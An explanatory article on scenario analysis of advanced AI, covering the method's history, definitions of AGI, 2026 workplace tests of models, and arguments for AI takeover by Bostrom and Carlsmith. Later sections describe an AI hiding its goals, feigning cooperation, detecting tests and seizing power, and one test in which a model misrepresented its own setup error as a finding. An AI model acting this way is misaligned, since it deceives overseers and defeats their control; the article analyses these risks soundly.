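# Scenario analysis of advanced AI: takeover, concentration of power and the long-run future of intelligence

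## What a scenario is and how the method came to be used for AI

Scenario analysis is the study of the future through detailed accounts of how events could unfold. Analysts in the United States developed it in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and large companies and governments later adopted it for planning. Researchers now use it to study advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Some of their scenarios describe AI systems taking control from humanity. In others, a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check, or institutions gradually stop depending on human work and consent. A few authors look centuries ahead and ask what kinds of intelligent life might exist and who or what would shape them.

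*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reports that scholars who study the future admit to considerable confusion about what "scenario" means. Giving separate names to four kinds of writing clears up much of it.

### Four ways to write about the same event

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that can later be scored against events. A scenario forecast is a scenario offered as its authors' single best guess, with dates and quantities. A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think should happen.

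Take an invented development: an AI company lets AI systems direct its research.

| Form | The development in that form |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Suppose AI systems become better than the company's staff at choosing experiments. Under pressure from a rival, the company stops checking their choices. The rival does the same to keep up, and soon nobody at either company can explain why the newest systems work. |
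| Forecast | There is a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2029 at least one large AI company will let AI systems choose most of its experiments without human approval. |
| Scenario forecast | Our best guess is this. In March 2028 the leading company lets AI systems choose half of its experiments. By September they choose nine-tenths, and research runs three times as fast as before. The rival follows in January 2029. |
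| Prescriptive scenario | In 2028 the two companies agree that a human team must approve every large experiment, and government inspectors check that it does. The handover takes ten years instead of one. |

Critics have to test each of these differently. Anyone can check the forecast on the first day of 2030, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 30 percent estimate was sound, and judging a forecaster takes many such questions. The plain scenario gives no date or likelihood, so a critic must ask whether each event would lead to the next, for example whether a company would really stop checking. Critics can challenge the scenario forecast in both ways. For the prescriptive scenario, they can dispute whether the companies could reach such an agreement and whether it would do any good. AI 2027, a dated story that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario forecast, and the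 same group's AI 2040 is a prescriptive scenario.

Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computer scientists use the method, cites a division into predictive scenarios, which describe what will happen, explorative scenarios, which describe what can happen, and normative scenarios, which describe how people could reach a chosen goal. The review also repeats a warning that scenarios are always selective and political, however neutral their writers try to be. Even a writer who only wants to explore possible futures has to leave some out.

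### Plausibility and probability

A scenario is plausible if a well-informed reader can see how each step could lead to the next and knows of nothing that rules the story out. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to count the scenario as "occurrable", which is a low standard. Wilkinson and Kupers recount in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, at first let his team consider any scenario that logical argument could not refute, but later decided that this let in too many to be useful.

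Adding detail to a scenario often makes it more plausible, because the detail shows how the events could come about, but it can never make the scenario more probable. The chance that two things both happen cannot exceed the chance of either one, so each added detail lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

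People readily rate a detailed story as more likely than one part of it alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, suggested that scenario planning helps managers partly by exploiting this error. In his account, managers are too confident in a narrow range of futures, and a vivid story pushes them to widen it. If he is right, the vivid detail that helps scenarios broaden people's thinking also makes them a poor guide to probability.

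Planners have argued for decades over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) sets out both positions. Opponents say that numbers make a story look like a prediction and draw attention to the most likely future, when an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. They add that teams can usually agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is. Another difficulty is that the probabilities of four stories add up to 100 percent only if the stories cover everything that could happen, which four stories about 2050 never do.

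Millett favours assigning probabilities to scenarios where an organisation is comfortable with them. He argues that executives drift towards the scenarios they want anyway, and that probabilities force them to consider likely futures they dislike and to explain their assumptions. He had run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly using a probabilistic method from the Battelle research institute. Experts listed up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities, and judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the probability of the others. A computer then worked out which combinations came up most often. The results still depend on expert judgement, but critics can identify the specific judgements they disagree with.

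### From nuclear war to the oil market

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, in 1947. Its analysts were preparing for a kind of war that had never taken place, so the nuclear age called for theory over experience, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* puts it. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces Kahn's method to a distinction that he and his colleague Irwin Mann drew in a 1957 survey of RAND's techniques. "Statistical uncertainty" covers random variation, such as how many of a thousand engines will fail, and analysts can calculate it. "Real uncertainty" arises where people start from different assumptions and want different things, and Kahn and Mann thought that calculation did not work there. Kahn used stories to deal with real uncertainty, and he wanted each one to show, step by step,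 how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. In the institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, part of a 1967 book, he and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios can, among other things, supply artificial "case histories" where real examples are scarce. They also answered two objections that critics of AI scenarios still raise. The first was that only a paranoid mind would invent such plots and provocations. They replied that planners have a duty to study the ways things can go wrong. The second was that scenarios lose touch with reality. They replied that nobody yet knows the reality in question, so critics should fault particular scenarios rather than the method. By the same reasoning, an unknown future cannot confirm a scenario any more than it can refute one. Kahn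 and Wiener did not claim to predict the future. They valued plausibility but warned against considering only plausible scenarios, because history often takes turns that observers would have found implausible.

Shell took up the idea in the late 1960s. At the time, its planners looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes an early trial at Shell's French company. The planners chose two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them to get four scenarios. Wack was disappointed, because combining obvious uncertainties gave managers four simplistic, conflicting strategies and no way to choose between them.

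It helped to separate uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose effects have yet to arrive. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the flood will predictably reach the towns downstream within days. Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in oil by comparing each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both, so those with the most oil would gain by leaving some of it in the ground, while demand kept rising. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers a family of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975. They also described the comfortable future that most managers expected, and showed that it required three "miracles": huge finds in every oil region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no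 war or accident in a market without spare capacity.

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973 and made the method famous, but the evidence behind that fame is thin. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed nearly all the surviving veterans and found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They credit the practice with making managers more comfortable with an open future. *Polyscene* (2026), which presents a program for generating scenarios, describes the evidence as mixed on whether scenarios cure tunnel vision and similar biases.

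### The two-by-two procedure

Crossing two uncertainties had disappointed Wack, but it later became the standard way to build scenarios. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, promoted it through the consulting firm Global Business Network. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, teaches a version of it.

A group of at least eight to twelve people first lists the forces that drive change in its field, from politics and economics to law and the environment. The members chart each force by importance and uncertainty, and keep those that rank high on both. They turn each of these into a line between two opposite outcomes, then choose two lines that are independent of each other. For AI, they might choose how fast the technology improves and how many organisations control the best systems. Crossing these lines gives four worlds,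 in which progress is either fast or slow and either few or many organisations control the best systems. The group describes daily life, work and politics in each world, gives it a neutral name, and writes it up as a story. Officials can then test a policy against all four. GO-Science expects no single story to come true, though parts of several may.

The procedure uses only two lines because people would lose patience with more. Three would give eight worlds and ten would give 1,024. It also produces descriptions of end states, with little about how they come about. Millett points out that this changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, and the corporate planners of the 1970s turned them into alternative end states. Both kinds exist for AI. In July 2026 GO-Science published five futures for 2030, which range from slower progress than expected to a takeoff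 in progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Writers on AI takeover usually use Kahn's kind, because their readers doubt that any sequence of events could lead to one.

### Why researchers write scenarios about AI

A few terms recur in this work. Programmers produce the behaviour of a modern AI system by training it, not by writing out rules. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the system until it does well on a great many examples and tasks. Training and running these systems take computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by writing and running programs, with little human supervision. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, and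 a misaligned system has different goals. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The word can also refer to the speed of that transition. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

No society has been through a takeoff or an AI takeover, so nobody can estimate from past cases how often they end badly. Kahn had the same problem with nuclear war. The factors that would shape the outcome also affect one another. More computing power allows developers to train better agents, better agents speed up AI research, and faster research leaves less time to check alignment, especially if a rival is close behind. An analyst who estimates each of these separately can miss their combined effect, whereas someone writing a scenario has to say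 what happens to all of them at each step.

Governments and companies must also act before the evidence is complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, compares their situation to defence planning. Military planners prepare for attacks without first agreeing on how probable they are, and they pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. A forecast alone is of limited use, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still does not know whether a given policy would change that chance.

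Wack's scenarios at Shell drew on years of expertise in the oil business, and his colleague Ted Newland told Millett he could not see how the method would carry over to other industries. Wack looked for future events that were already determined, such as flooding downstream after heavy rain on the upper Ganges. The growth of computing power is somewhat similar because, as Sarma and colleagues note, it follows from the economics of hardware. Scenario writers have much less basis for predicting what goals a future AI system will acquire in training or how governments will respond to it.

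Researchers have therefore approached AI scenarios in several ways. Reasoned arguments let readers check whether a path to takeover or concentrated power is coherent and which premises it needs. Dated narratives show what people should expect to see, month by month, if a particular view is right. Numerical models show which dates follow from which assumptions and how far the dates move when an assumption changes slightly. Analysts use sets of contrasting futures to test whether a policy would work in more than one world. Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, can reveal choices that a lone author would miss. Psychologists can test experimentally whether reading a scenario changes how likely people think it is. Comparing predictions with events shows which have held up so far, and surveys record how probable researchers consider the outcomes and how widely they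 disagree.

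## How scenarios define human-level and superhuman AI

In stories about AI taking power, the key moment is usually when an AI system becomes able to do something new, such as run a company's research without human help. Writers have not settled on common names for these moments. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive to people using the term for different things. They add that people with similar training still disagree substantially when they share a definition and look at the same data.

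Loosely, AGI is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. An exact definition has to specify which people and what work.

### Goals, speed and numbers

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. This definition covers people, animals and chess programs, and does not require consciousness or good intentions. Tegmark saw no sense in measuring every intelligent system by a single number, such as an IQ, because a program that plays only chess and one that plays only Go can each reach a goal that the other cannot.

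Tegmark's book Life 3.0 is named after the last of three stages of life, which he defined by what a living thing can redesign. He called its body hardware and its knowledge and skills software. A bacterium (Life 1.0) gets both from evolution and learns almost nothing in its lifetime. Humans (Life 2.0) design much of their own software by learning things like languages and trades, but mostly keep the bodies they were born with. Life 3.0 would redesign both. The stages measure control over one's own design rather than skill, so an AI could outperform every human scientist and still fall short of Life 3.0 if it could not change its hardware. That makes the stages more useful for thinking about the far future than for marking the steps of a takeover.

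In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, and could solve problems that no number of ordinary people could.

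Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) affect a scenario's plot differently. A fast mind still has to wait while people build a factory or an experiment runs its course, and a collective does best on problems that divide into parts. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually create the other two, and later writers often combine them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, describes, as a minimum, a large number of well-coordinated AIs, each more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

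### Measuring AI against people

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach, placing AI systems in a grid with five levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, notes that Morris and colleagues focused on what a system can do rather than how it does it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints part of the grid with example systems.

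| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
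| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a competent AI surgeon would have to match the median surgeon. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues placed chatbots such as ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI and listed no systems at the higher levels.

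The grid usefully separates depth from breadth, but it treats breadth crudely. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that it classifies every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. The word "most" is also imprecise, because two people with different lists of tasks can put the same system on different levels.

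Writers who adopt the grid also set their thresholds at different levels. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for the Competent level, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, and expects the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which is a much higher bar than beating the best individual. Under these definitions, a scenario that runs "from AGI to superintelligence" covers a far wider range of capability than one that starts at the best human expert and ends slightly above.

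In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such judgements with tests. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. The abilities include reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed, and storing new memories. Each counts for 10 percent of an AGI score, and 100 percent means AGI.

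GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned all ten points in mathematics and all ten in reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience as a new employee does.

The 57 percent score may not describe such a system well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in people an extreme deficit in one broad ability usually impairs overall functioning, so a fair score should not let strengths elsewhere cancel it. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would have brought its total to zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but points out that adapting and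 weighting the tests for machines is a matter of discretion, no matter how well established the theory behind them is.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately did not test physical skills or specialised professional knowledge, and they say that their score does not directly predict automation. An AI could therefore reach 100 percent and still be unable to do a particular person's job.

### Defining AI by the work it replaces

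Other definitions are based on the work AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, narrowed the definition to the work of an AI company. The group expects AI to change the world fastest once it speeds up AI research, so its first milestones are about that research.

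AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with a progress multiplier, the number of times faster research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress, and excludes gains from more computing power.

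| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5 percent of its computing power, a company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. |
| Automated coder | AI can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. |
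| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI beats the company's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats its median researcher. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the typical professional, at virtually every cognitive task. |

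The superhuman coder comes from the research published with *AI 2027* in 2025. Its two factors of 30 multiply, so the company would gain 900 times the coding labour it would have if all its engineers were as good as its best one. The project later replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, added TED-AI and reworded other milestones. In 2025, a superhuman AI researcher was an AI that could do the best human researcher's job, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The two superintelligent milestones meant only AI "vastly" or "much" better than the best human.

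The most likely reason for the first change is practical. A company could stop needing human programmers, and so remove a limit on its research, well before its agents were 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Outsiders can also find out more easily whether a company still employs programmers than how many agents it could run on a twentieth of its chips. TED-AI fills a gap in the older list, which had no name for AI that was better than experts in every field but not yet far better.

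The new wording has its own problems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company might prefer AIs alone to people alone and still get more done with both, so human researchers could still be useful when a scenario reaches this milestone. An AI somewhat worse than the best researcher might also qualify if the company could run enough copies. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI both as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. AI could meet these two descriptions years apart, because the few tasks that "virtually all" leaves out may be the ones that keep people in many jobs. And "twice the margin" is meaningful only if someone can measure research ability on a scale with equal steps, which nobody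 has done yet.

### How the wording moves the date

Forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date was 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than people. Their median date was 2116, 69 years later.

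Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The questions do not support this explanation, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. If the questions are taken literally, the second date should be no later than the first, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better than people could do any job.

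People probably picture an "occupation" differently from a task. Someone asked about tasks may think of separate pieces of work with clear results, whereas someone asked about surgeons thinks of everything a surgeon deals with in a day. Before the second question, the survey also asked about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated. Neither explanation tells us which date to believe. The order of the answers makes sense only as a result of how people respond to questions, which should make readers wary of any single date from this survey.

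Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The survey asked some respondents for the year in which the probability would reach 50 percent and others for the probability by a given year, and the second group's answers implied later dates. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues called this the most recent large survey of experts. Its respondents answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, so it is a better guide to the effect of wording than to current opinion.

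"Every task" also includes physical work. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading AI models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts and could play a toy piano, but that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. That failure is enough to show that machines do not yet meet the survey's definition, though it is irrelevant under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

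### Abilities that do not rise together

A scale of AI levels works best if a system is about equally good at different hard tasks. The abilities of late-2026 systems are more uneven. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released that September scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. These scores leave almost no room for the tests to measure further improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

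The research group Epoch AI tested such models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model was given a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Staff then marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues.

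*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on all 11 tasks. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

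A second round in November used newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for an employee. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work.

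This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do unsupervised, but it comes from a small number of tasks at one research organisation, whose staff also marked the results. The choice of tasks also biases the test against AI. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will always score badly on the rest, even as they take over more of the work.

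In tests on freelance projects, AI still usually falls short of paid professionals, but the gap is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's finished project is at least as good as a paid professional's, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 percent when the index came out in 2025 to 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, in mid-2026.

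Even the ranking of models depends on which ability is measured. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

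Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, calls this condition "jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), on his site One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. The model produced six working games for a small light-up keyboard from a single request, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for programming the device. He points out that his definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Brockman and Mollick therefore reached different verdicts within about two months, and Epoch's staff concluded that they could not hand over their work to AI.

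### Whether to keep the levels

Scenario writers still have good reason to use levels. A dated story needs points at which the situation changes, and critics can check whether AI has reached a named milestone and whether the predicted effects followed. Governments also need milestones, which can be defined without settling what intelligence is. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should reconsider plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research.

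One objection to definitions based on general ability is that an AI's power may not depend on it at all. An AI that could break into most computer networks would be dangerous even if it were bad at designing charts. AI companies already assess dangerous abilities one by one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity and in "High" for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. The same model met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for ordinary office work. A scenario in which nothing serious happens until AI beats experts at everything would overlook a model like this.

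The number of copies also matters, because a level that describes one copy of a model is a poor guide to what a thousand can do together, or to what their owner could do with a million. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system.

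Access to a model's capabilities also varies. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. Two groups can therefore use a system at the same "level" and have very different powers. In a scenario where a small group seizes control, who holds the unrestricted version may matter more than how capable the model is.

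An alternative to a ladder of milestones is to rate many tasks separately. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* borrows the method of O\*NET, a database that economists use to break jobs down into tasks. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These scores show which tasks still need people, a detail that a single milestone hides, but a scenario that updated all of them every month would be hard to follow.

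*AI 2027* rates its fictional AI systems separately on different skills. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human but is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at choosing which ones are worth doing. The scenario gives Agent-2 a progress multiplier of three. Whether that figure is right depends on how much faster research would go if AI did the experiments and people still had to choose them.

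## Reasoned arguments: how AI systems could take power

An AI that does research better than any human has power over people only if it controls something they need or fear. Anyone arguing that AI could take over has to explain how it would get that control and why nobody could take it back. In the best-known argument, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one AI system overtakes everyone else and then seizes power. Later writers kept only some of his steps, and several describe humans losing control without any AI seizing power.

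### Bostrom's takeover in four phases

Bostrom's story rests on two claims about goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI would not necessarily care about people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that runs a factory would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could reach its goal if someone switched it off. An AI could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them.

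The takeover begins with a pre-criticality phase, in which programmers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still depends on their help. The recursive self-improvement phase starts when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement helps it make the next one, so its abilities grow rapidly in an intelligence explosion. By the end of this phase, the AI is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money.

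In the covert preparation phase, the AI hides its goals and behaves cooperatively while it gathers resources, because people who knew its goals might still be able to stop it. The overt implementation phase starts when it no longer needs secrecy. It might then attack people directly, or they might die because it has taken the land and energy they depend on for its own purposes. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows much the same course.

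The covert phase could be long. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* points out that a system that does not age does not have to hurry. Waiting is also risky for the AI, though, because its owners might replace it or another developer might build a stronger AI with different goals.

The last phase works only if the AI has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of this as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". In Bostrom's account, whether any project gets that far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the gap between the leader and its rivals. If the takeoff lasts weeks and the next project is six months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects go through it together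 and none gets far ahead.

An AI with a lead over its rivals would also have to use that lead to take power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely to hold back, because it would not have the internal disagreements and caution that restrain governments.

The size of the lead is the most doubtful part of the account. In late 2026 the leading developers are close together, and which one is ahead depends on the ability measured. One system could gain a decisive advantage from that position only if the takeoff were very fast or the leader stopped its rivals from catching up.

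### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out an argument about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. The argument doesn't require a single dominant AI or an extremely fast takeoff.

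Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so the six figures can be multiplied together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
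| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent and called it unstable. It ranged from about 1 percent with low figures for the premises to about 40 percent with high ones. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

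Premise 1 is a forecast that Carlsmith did not defend in detail. It requires superiority only at some powerful tasks, which weakens any objection based on Epoch AI's workplace trials. OpenAI already rates one model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

One objection to premise 2 comes from the researcher Eric Drexler, who has argued that narrow AI tools could do much of the work that people expect to require planning agents. Carlsmith took this seriously, because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do the same task. He replied that narrow tools can add up to an agent. One program might generate business plans, a second predict their profits, a third predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divide them into tasks. Together they would act as an agent trying to make money, even though no single program has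 that goal. People could do some of the steps themselves, until competition made them too slow. Companies now sell agents openly, which makes premise 2 much more plausible than it was in 2021. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's estimates for the other four gives an overall probability of 9.9 percent.

Premise 3 divides researchers most. Developers only need an AI that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. They can train against any power-seeking they observe, and no company wants a product that steals from its customers. Carlsmith thought this might well be enough, so he put the premise's probability no higher than 40 percent. He worried that training rewards behaviour without letting developers directly set or inspect the goals behind it. A system that behaved well only to be released would pass the same tests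 as an aligned one.

Such a system would have to know when it was being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, includes a separate condition that some AI systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers have since seen some of this behaviour in real systems, mostly in tests. Premise 3 could also be true without deception, if managers misjudged a profitable system or knowingly took the risk.

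A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and thought companies, courts and regulators would have good reasons to act on them, so premise 4 holds only if all these warnings fail. He still thought the premise more likely than not to be true, because many organisations would be able to use such systems, the least careful would go first, and the others would feel pressure to follow. Most of the harm would also fall on people who had no say in the decision.

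The objection to premise 5 is that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of defeating humanity. An AI that outperforms any individual may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems that work as intended. It would need money, computing power, factories or human helpers, and people might notice it acquiring them. Societies have also retreated from dangerous technologies. The United States and other countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and nobody clones humans. Carlsmith replied that people might correct each incident without solving the underlying problem. If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, careful developers fall behind. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years because acting sooner would be too risky for them.

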